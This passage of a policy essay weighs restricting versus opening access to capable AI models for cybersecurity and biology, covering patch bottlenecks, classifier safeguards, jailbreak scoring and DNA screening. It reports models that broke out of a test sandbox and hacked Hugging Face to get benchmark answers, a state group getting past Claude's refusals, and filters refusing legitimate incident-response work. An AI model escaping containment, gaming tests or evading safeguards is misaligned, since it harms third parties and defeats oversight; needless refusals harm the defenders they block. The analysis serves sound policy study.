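| Crashes that also occur in the latest version | 35 | Measured |
| Distinct new flaws | 9 | Measured |
| Flaws with a repair | about 2.6 | 10 in 34, as in the whole study |
| Equivalent number repaired on every machine after 107 days | about 1.3 | Half of affected systems have the repair |

On these assumptions, users get about 15% of the protection that nine installed repairs would give. The eventual figure is probably higher, because maintainers will have kept patching after the paper appeared. It took about 84 crashes to find each new flaw, mainly because the models were working on old versions. When the researchers told GPT-5 to look for new flaws in the latest versions of 431 projects, 56 crashes led to 22 flaws. Better searching can remove most of the waste before confirmation, but it doesn't help with the last two steps.

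### The slowest step and the head start

Over a long enough period, the number of repairs depends on the step with the least capacity:

repairs completed ≈ length of the head start × monthly capacity of the slowest step

Suppose a scanner finds 1,000 real flaws a month, reviewers can confirm 300, and maintainers can repair 100. A five-month head start produces about 500 repairs. A scanner that found twice as many flaws would still lead to only 500 repairs and would leave more flaws waiting. Paying for enough help to repair 200 a month would produce 1,000 repairs, as many as another five months of restriction would at the original rate.

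Each repair also takes time to reach users. For browser exploits, the head start of 2026 lasted 143 days at most. If a patch takes two weeks to write and half of users install it within 107 days, the finder has the first 22 days to discover the flaw, confirm it and report it. If the report comes later, most users are still exposed when the head start ends. Fixes reach users much faster when software updates itself. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview.

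Flaws waiting to be fixed do not stay secret either. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. From January 2027, the company will therefore give maintainers 30 days before it publishes a serious flaw and 45 days for any other, instead of 90. It will agree to longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

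The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers will soon find the flaw anyway. Otherwise it does more harm than good, because the maintainer has two fewer months to fix the flaw and attackers get a published description of it. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but hasn't given a rate, so outsiders can't tell how often each case applies.

### What the figures count

People on both sides quote large numbers about AI and software flaws, and the numbers count quite different things.

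| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Serious flaws that Glasswing partners had found in their software by 22 May 2026 |
| 37,966 | Possible flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged in open-source software by 2 November |
| 4,866 | Flaws on Anthropic's public ledger that maintainers had received but Anthropic hadn't marked fixed |
| 217 | Flaws on the same ledger that Anthropic had marked fixed |
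| 629 | Flaws for which Anthropic knew of a published repair, including those where the maintainer never replied |
| 2,436 | Flaws that Z.AI listed in 269 open-source projects in August |
| More than 1,400 | Flaws that Microsoft fixed in October |
| More than 100,000 | Flaws from all finders that entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November |

The first figure, 10,000, is the hardest to check. It comes from about 50 partners examining software that is often private, and Anthropic hasn't said how many of the flaws they have repaired. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which count toward the 10,000. It thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

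Outsiders can check the open-source work, and VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has done so repeatedly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the results "a staggering failure". In early November, Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries, or 5,276 after excluding 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 217 of these were fixed, 4,866 were with maintainers and 193 had yet to be reported. Anthropic had therefore marked about 4% as fixed, only 15 of them since September.

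Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard, a separate page of totals, which showed a higher figure of 629 repairs. VulnCheck had noticed the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 repairs and the ledger 202. Over roughly two months, the dashboard count rose by 208 and the ledger count by 15. VulnCheck itself complains that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so the ledger is poor evidence that repairs have stalled.

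Even the higher count is only 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On 22 May the share was 6%, or 97 of 1,596, according to a message on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026), a security project. Repair is improving, but it would have to be much faster to keep pace with the nearly 12,000 possible flaws that Anthropic added between September and November.

Nobody knows how many of the 37,966 vulnerability candidates are real. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The other five-sixths had received no such review. Anthropic's 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. Mythos Preview's severity ratings are less reliable. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical,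 and agreed with that rating for only 1,094.

Unreviewed reports can be much worse. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends the results straight to maintainers who ask for them. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic. He judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, and he was still undecided on nine. This is only one project, but it shows that when a company stops paying people to sort its findings, volunteer maintainers have to do the sorting.

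Z.AI published its own ledger, *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger"), in August. The company rated 1,097 of the 2,436 flaws high or critical and had made 53 public. The ledger supports the claim that GLM models can find old flaws (the oldest dates from 1981), but its headline totals don't include repairs, so it doesn't show that anyone is safer. Z.AI also opened OpenVuln, which scans code repositories with GLM-5.3, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

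The last two rows of the table cover much more than these programmes. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft's October total of patched flaws was higher than that of any earlier full year, and that Microsoft credited language models. The worldwide total of recorded flaws was more than twice that of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

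### Was the alarm overdone?

Attackers have used only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, Clubic adds, and this share has hardly changed. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic, an even lower share, and concluded that the story of danger "isn't adding up". Microsoft's researchers also see attacks concentrated in a small subset of flaws with severe effects (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026, *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*). If attackers never exploit most flaws, a backlog of thousands, or a model that can find thousands more, is less frightening than it sounds.

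This is a good argument against counting flaws as a measure of danger. It is a weaker argument against restriction, partly because attackers who use a steady share of recorded flaws will use more of them as the total grows. If the share was 1.4% in both years, attackers used fewer than 700 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026. Break-ins wouldn't necessarily double, since a gang can switch to a new flaw without attacking more people.

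The figure for 2026 will also rise as attackers exploit more of the year's flaws. Heaton's *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (2026) measured the gap between publication and confirmed exploitation for 1,656 flaws in a US government catalogue. The median was 272 days, and 47% took more than a year. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) found faster exploitation, with attackers hitting 36% of the 332 exploited flaws it tracked within a day of publication. The two results are not directly comparable, because CrowdSec looked at flaws exploited between late 2024 and mid-2026 and recorded the first attack its servers saw, whereas the government catalogue began in 2021 and contains many flaws that were already old by then. Some flaws clearly need repair within hours, but attackers can still use others years later.

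It is also unclear why only two of the 442 flaws were exploited. Project Glasswing may have gotten the flaws repaired in time, or most of them may have been harmless all along. To find out, someone would need to test how many of the 442 a capable model can turn into working exploits on unrepaired systems.

If only a small minority of flaws matter, maintainers could in principle repair those and leave the rest, and scanning would come much closer to replacing restriction. But they would need to know which flaws matter, and a scanner that marks nearly everything urgent doesn't help them decide what to repair first. Cornelißen mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%.

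### Code that nobody repairs

Scanning could make restriction unnecessary if repairs reached most machines before attackers had a comparable model. This is realistic for a browser with paid staff and automatic updates, or for a company's own systems, because the organisation controls both the code and the people who can change it. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, with a model already on general sale. Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

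Volunteer projects are in a worse position. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Some projects have nobody to receive reports. FreeBSD, an operating system project, warned in a 2025 security notice that the library libxslt had no active maintainer and several unfixed flaws. People who use programs that depend on such a library may never have heard of it. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, where attackers can also read them, because its maintainers couldn't handle the number arriving privately.

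OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme with the security firm Trail of Bits to spare maintainers some of this work. Engineers review findings before maintainers see them and help to write the repairs. Cornelißen, who runs a small scanning service, says he checks every finding before reporting it, and that maintainers have fixed 80% of his 120 findings. His sample of fifteen projects is small, and he has an interest in the comparison, but his experience fits the idea that fewer, better reports lead to more repairs per report.

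Many devices can't be repaired even with plenty of help. Hugging Face pointed out in April that most old firmware, the software built into devices, is closed and no longer maintained. If a scan finds a flaw in an abandoned router, its owner has no update to install. The owner can replace the router or disconnect it from the internet, but many will never learn that they should. Restricting models that can write exploits can at least postpone attacks on these devices.

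### Scanning needs capable models

The case for scanning supports wider access to models because somebody has to run all the scans. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.AI argued advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams, not just the customers of a few closed providers. The company promised to audit selected projects and give their developers access to its model for defensive work.

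A few chosen organisations can't examine all the world's software, but that doesn't mean everyone needs the strongest model. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how a researcher found a new flaw by giving some guidance to Claude Opus 4.6, a generally available model. He then ran the same process on a different library with Z.AI's older GLM 5.1. Models differ mainly in how well they exploit flaws, so restricting exploit-writing leaves most scanning possible.

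It does make defenders' work harder, because a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw matters. Without one, a maintainer with 40 reports has to guess which to repair first. A company can avoid this problem by running a restricted model on the maintainer's behalf, testing which flaws are exploitable, and sending only the ranking and the proposed repairs. OSS Scanner and OpenVuln already run a strong model on other people's code without sharing its weights. OpenVuln would work equally well if Z.AI had never published GLM-5.3.

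Open weights are more useful for code that the owner won't upload, such as a bank's or an arms manufacturer's. Such organisations are also the most likely to pass vetting, but they would then have to trust an American company and the US government with their code. A small foreign manufacturer that can't pass vetting has the strongest claim to an open model.

Neither kind of access gives maintainers more time. CNCF asks companies to pay for professional help with sorting reports and to free expert employees to work on open-source repairs. Such help would lead to more repairs whether the best models were open, closed or available only to vetted users, and it would make any future head start more useful.

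## Can monitoring how a model is used replace limits on who uses it?

For a closed model, monitoring can replace limits on users for most purposes, but not for the most dangerous security work. Anthropic sells access to Claude Fable 5 to the general public, though it has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, and relies on filters and records to prevent harm. The filters work worst for security professionals, whose ordinary work looks like an attack, so those users still need vetting. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it.

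### How the safeguards on Fable 5 work

Fable 5 has several layers of protection besides the classifiers, which check both requests and answers. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, searches stored records for patterns of misuse, and can ban accounts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that no layer is perfect and says the company relies on the combination. If three layers each independently missed 10% of harmful requests, only 0.1% would get past all three. The real figure would probably be higher, because a request that gets past one layer may well get past another.

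Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers to sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by attacking it, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
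| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find, listing an organisation's public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow |

Professionals do high-risk dual-use work every day. Anthropic says this work is distinguished from crime by who does it and with what authorisation, and that a classifier can't reliably identify either from the text of a request. So Anthropic blocks these requests from the public and sends professionals to its verification programme, which means it still limits who may use the model for the tasks that worry it most.

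The classifiers also block many requests that Anthropic believes are harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so a harmful one is less likely to pass as innocent. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Because Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests, a programmer with an innocent question usually gets a somewhat worse answer rather than no answer.

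Stored records reveal things that can't be seen in a single exchange. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the research firm Forrester reports that Anthropic says it keeps data for 30 days to catch new kinds of attack, misuse that spans several requests, and new ways around the safeguards, and to reduce false alarms. This storage reduces privacy, because a company that sends confidential code has to trust Anthropic with a copy. Forrester also warns that records kept for safety are now close to being potentially visible to the government.

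Anthropic knows much less about who its ordinary customers are than about what they ask. After a report that the safeguards had failed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everybody in June. Bans also work poorly if the developer can't recognise a banned person who opens a new account.

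### How serious is a failure?

The June report came from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

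Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI examined the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

People in the industry call a technique for getting past a model's safeguards a jailbreak, and they had no agreed way to judge how bad one was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level should be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four points:

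- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth, or how many targets and kinds of attack it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique

The sum of the four scores sets the level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick remedy, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy it is to use.

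Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before it was known would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon technique would apparently also score 0 under this rule, if Anthropic's account of the evidence is right.

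This is the idea of marginal risk applied to a single failure, and it seems right in principle. But Anthropic has an interest in the result when it scores failures of its own product, so the scores would be more credible if outsiders assigned them. The rule also implies that a filter on a closed model prevents less harm as open models gain the same ability, while customers still have to deal with its false alarms. By late September, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was writing browser exploits almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview. A jailbreak that unlocked exploit-writing at that level would have helped an attacker a lot in June, but much less in October.

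Anthropic also invites outsiders to report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service that handles reports of security flaws. It hopes that friendly researchers will find serious jailbreaks before criminals do. That seems reasonable for techniques that many people could find, but a criminal who finds an effective one has no reason to report it.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose a developer receives a million requests about security, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

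malicious requests caught = 100 × 0.95 = 95

legitimate requests flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of flags that are correct = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Malicious requests are so rare that even this accurate-sounding classifier raises about 105 false flags for each correct one. If the developer banned everyone it flagged, nearly all of those people would be innocent. Checking each flag for five minutes would take staff about 840 hours.

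Catching more malicious requests would barely change this. A classifier that caught all 100 would still flag 9,999 legitimate requests. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help far more, cutting that number to about 1,000. But a classifier can reach that rate only if legitimate requests look different from malicious ones, and in dual-use work they often don't.

An average rate also doesn't show who receives the false alarms. As Tech Jacks Solutions remarks, it means little to people whose questions tend to trigger the filter. Someone who studies malware may trigger it far more often than a web designer. Anthropic's figure for how often its filters step in is under 5% of sessions. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took this for a false alarm rate and complained that the filter reacted far more often in his company's tests, even to terms that defenders use routinely. But the figure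 includes correct flags, and it covers all sessions, most of which presumably have nothing to do with security. If one session in 25 concerned security, the filter could interrupt every one of them and the figure would still be only 4%.

Anthropic has since reduced the interruptions. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Logan Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell, reports that users of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer per session. In the example, a 60% cut would leave about 4,000 false alarms. The 60% figure doesn't show how much more accurate the filter became, because a looser filter also interrupts less.

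Vetting changes the calculation because it adds information that isn't in the request. Suppose vetted users send 80% of the legitimate requests, and the developer turns the filter off for those users. Suppose also that five of the 100 malicious requests come from vetted accounts, perhaps through stolen logins. The table compares the ordinary filter with a stricter one that catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 3% of legitimate ones.

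| Policy | Malicious requests let through | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter for everyone | 5 | 9,999 |
| Stricter filter for everyone | 1 | 29,997 |
| Ordinary filter, with vetted users exempt | 10 | about 2,000 |
| Stricter filter, with vetted users exempt | 6 | about 6,000 |

Exempting vetted users from the filter and tightening it for everyone else lets through almost as few malicious requests as the ordinary filter does, and causes 40% fewer false alarms. Legitimate users who can't pass the vetting, such as students, are worse off because they face a stricter filter.

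The result also depends on attackers rarely getting vetted accounts, and they have more reason to steal an account without filters. If 30 of the malicious requests came from vetted accounts, the last policy in the table would let through about 31. Vetted users therefore need monitoring too. With records, the developer can watch for sudden departures from an account owner's usual behavior without blocking anything in the meantime.

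### Catching misuse after it starts

Records and bans work more slowly than classifiers, and an attacker may do damage before anyone reacts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

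The group had got past the model's training to refuse such work. Claude then carried out an estimated 80–90% of the campaign, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The model made mistakes, such as inventing login details, but at its busiest it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but the attackers had already succeeded against a small number of their targets.

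The filters failed here, but the monitoring still limited the damage by cutting off the attackers' tool and giving victims a warning they might not otherwise have received. But ten days is a long time against an attacker working at that speed, and a government that breaks into a ministry may need only a few hours to copy what it wants. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how often monitoring succeeds, because the company's reports don't include the campaigns it missed.

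Identity checks might not have kept this group out, since a state can supply convincing documents or use someone else's account. The checks would probably work better against ordinary criminals, who have fewer resources. Anthropic said afterwards that it had expanded its detection and developed better classifiers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a security team investigating an attack urgently needed a commercial model but could not get past the filters. The attack came from OpenAI's own models. OpenAI (2026) was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on ExploitGym, a set of exploit-writing tasks. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, it had reduced their refusals and run them without the classifiers that protect its public service.

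The test machines had no direct internet access and could install software only through an intermediary server, which fetched and stored packages. The models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They got in with a rigged dataset that made one of the company's servers run their commands, collected login credentials there, and took test solutions from a production database. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that the models were only trying to solve ExploitGym.

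Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company detected it with an alarm system that uses AI to pick out real threats among routine warnings. The company wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also meant that the stolen credentials in the log weren't sent outside the company.

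The known damage was limited. The attackers reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public. It later reported no sign that anyone had extracted data in bulk. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that these findings cover only the systems and logs that investigators examined. OpenAI also found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other companies' services.

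Hugging Face didn't say whose models had refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, at least the Fable refusals were false alarms, because Anthropic's rules list log analysis and incident response among the benign uses that its classifiers shouldn't block. The wide safety margin would be a likely cause.

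People drew different lessons from this. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said the incident supported "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". In its more modest written advice, his company recommended that defenders have a capable model ready on their own machines before an emergency, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) emphasised that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model only after trying others without success. Strict filters on American models may therefore make Western defenders more dependent on Chinese ones.

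Supporters of restriction can point to the attack, in which models without their usual safeguards broke into a real company. OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger protection during tests, and it admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Admission a week earlier would have been more useful, because a defender has no time to apply for permission during an attack.

OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* suggests another remedy. It argues that the provider refused because it couldn't check where the logs came from. The provider could have made a narrow exception if Hugging Face had been able to prove that the logs came from its own systems and that an authorised team was investigating. OpenMined, a non-profit, develops technology for this kind of proof, so it has a stake in the idea. Such proof would help with logs, but much less with a request to write an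 exploit, because the danger there depends on what the user does next.

The incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from having some capable open model, but weaker evidence that they need the strongest models as open weights. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this work, even though it was about four months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, according to CAISI. Vetting in advance could probably have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company.

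### Why monitoring fails for downloaded weights

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.AI said it had built systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. As AISI points out, a developer can't apply screening and monitoring universally once the weights are public, so the only one of these safeguards in a downloaded copy is the training.

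That training is a weak barrier. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests, and the model refused most of them. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks without malicious wording, it refused none, even though each task could run to 300 turns.

This helps to explain a starker result from SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2 does refuse some things, as CAISI found, but it seems to react more to a stated bad purpose than to a dangerous task, and attackers have no reason to state their purpose.

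Later open models did no better. When CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Fasano and colleagues measured bypass rates of 64% to 100% for GLM-5.3.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without a company's filters, but tested the American models with their companies' filters in place. Z.AI's own service may refuse more requests than CAISI's copy did, but the comparison is still relevant to misuse because an attacker can also choose to run the model without filters. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on the danger, since it only tried different requests and did not remove the model's refusals. The difference between a 64% and a 100% bypass rate therefore matters mainly for attackers who don't know how to remove the refusals.

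Saxe favours wide access, but he worries about this privacy. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that criminals could use private models to run teams of hacking agents, much as the spies did with Claude in 2025. Anthropic was able to ban the spies and warn their targets because the spies were using its servers. If they had used a downloaded model, no developer would have seen the attack, and the targets would have had to notice it themselves, as Hugging Face did.

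The attacks may also be hard to count. Donweb's blog (2026) cites Lambert as saying that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is mildly reassuring, but Hugging Face had a log of 17,000 events and couldn't tell which model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Investigators can sometimes find out, as the FBI did when it linked many of the ARTEX attacks to DeepSeek's models. In other cases a victim may never learn whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or none.

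Monitoring by the companies that host open models could still stop attackers who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves. Most hosts would have to take part, though, because attackers could otherwise move to one that didn't screen.

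## Does the answer differ for biology?

The case for restricting some access is stronger in biology than in computer security, and many people who want open models for security work accept this. A developer can fix a software flaw in days or weeks and copy the fix to millions of machines, but there is no equivalent way to patch human bodies. Even the covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, first reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and health services then had to inject people one at a time.

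Wide access also helps defenders less directly in biology than in software security. A security engineer who uses a model to find a software flaw can usually fix it, but a biologist who learns from a model how someone might make a disease more dangerous may have nothing to fix. Models can also speed up work on drugs and vaccines, but most of those benefits take years to arrive.

For the same reason, a short head start helps less in biology. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox in a few months, but developing a vaccine and giving it to most of the world would take longer. In the delay calculation, the possible harm L is much larger than for most computer attacks, but the share f of that harm that a few months' delay would prevent may be tiny. Compared with computer security, biology therefore gives more reason to withhold certain knowledge indefinitely and less reason to delay a release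 by a few months.

On the other hand, dangerous biological information is harder to use than a software exploit, which can run as soon as a model has written it. Someone who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may fail at any stage without knowing why.

### Does AI help a beginner in the laboratory?

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, while the other half had only the internet. Nobody taught them or gave them a protocol,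 and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Nine successes are too few to rule out a real effect in either direction, so the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong answers in the task that involved analysing DNA, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

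Beginners gain much more from AI on tasks they can do entirely at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers had scores from experts using the internet for four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of those.

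| Trial | Task | Success with AI relative to internet only | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Finish all three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues | A typical laboratory task (pooled estimate) | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems at a computer | 4.16 times | 2.63 to 6.87 |

Small gains could still add up over a long project. If AI made each of the three core tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and the tasks were independent, a beginner would be about 2.7 times as likely to finish all three. The pooled analysis doesn't support an increase that large. It estimated that a beginner with AI was 1.32 times as likely to finish all three, with an upper limit of 2.35.

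The laboratory trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn lone beginners into virologists. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because the models have improved enormously and people have had more practice using them. It also leaves out the attacker who probably matters most, a trained biologist who has the practical skills but lacks a particular piece of knowledge. The computer-based result may be more relevant to that person.

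### Checking orders for DNA

An attacker needs materials, so companies that make DNA to order can stop some attacks that a model's safeguards miss. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that software screens each order for sequences linked to toxins or pathogens before the company makes anything.

The software compares both the DNA in an order and the protein it encodes with lists of dangerous sequences, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. It checks the protein because different DNA sequences can encode the same one. Companies also check the customer's identity and institution, and whether the stated research makes sense. The industry began doing this voluntarily in 2009.

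Scanning works well for natural sequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the makers of scanning tools a set of test sequences without saying which were dangerous. Every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous ones, as Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) report in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*.

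AI makes scanning harder. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Design tools can now change much of the chain while keeping the predicted shape, a bit like paraphrasing a sentence. A scanner that looks for chains similar to those of known dangerous proteins may then miss a redesigned version that could still work the same way.

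*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this danger that Microsoft researchers began in 2023. The researchers used open-source software to design variants of harmful proteins. *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* (Science News) puts the total at about 76,000 variants of 72 proteins. The scanning tools caught nearly all the natural versions but missed many of the variants, and one tool missed more than three-quarters of the potential toxins. Jacob Beal, whose team makes one of the tools, told The Tech (2025) that 10,000 altered versions of one toxin went through "like a hot knife through butter" in his first test.

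The researchers kept the problem secret while the toolmakers spent ten months on a repair, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. DNA companies around the world then received the patch. Afterwards the tools caught, on average, 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to work. A head start helped in this biology case because the flaw was in software.

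The study probably overstates how close anyone was to a usable weapon, since the team made none of the proteins and many might not have worked. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite a later laboratory study with harmless proteins, which suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to produce variants that still work and also escape the patched software. In their own follow-up, they cut the redesigned genes into short pieces. Two of the four patched tools still recognised pieces of 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) reliably, and the other two improved after an upgrade.

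These results are encouraging, though several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or scanning tools. The researchers warn that the method will fail if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Scanners would then have to predict what a sequence does, and no tool that can do this is ready for use yet. AI design is advancing quickly. In April 2025, the US National Academies reported that AI tools could not design a self-replicating virus from scratch. Five months later, as *ADAPT* recounts, scientists published the first working genomes written entirely by AI, for viruses that infect bacteria. Scanners could still recognise those genomes because they resembled natural ones closely enough.

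Google DeepMind has shown that a design tool can put a hidden mark in the proteins it creates, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A DNA company could then recognise a design from a responsible provider. A missing mark would prove little, because natural proteins have none and an attacker would choose a tool that doesn't add one.

### Restricting the data instead of the tool

*Science* rejected the first version of the 2025 paper because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce, but the details they needed could also help an attacker. Eric Horvitz, who led the project, then endowed a non-profit group to judge how much each applicant may see. The Tech reports that this was the first time *Science* had published a paper on such terms.

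Restricting access to details of which variants got past a scanner hinders legitimate work less than withholding a model does. The people who need those details are mostly those who build or test scanners, and vetting them is manageable. But the restriction offers only modest protection, because the design software is public and a skilled person could repeat much of the work.

### What DNA sellers now have to do

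No US law yet obliges every DNA seller to scan orders. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that works through the buyers. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists what a supplier must do to qualify:

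- scan every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a tool that NIST has verified
- verify its customers
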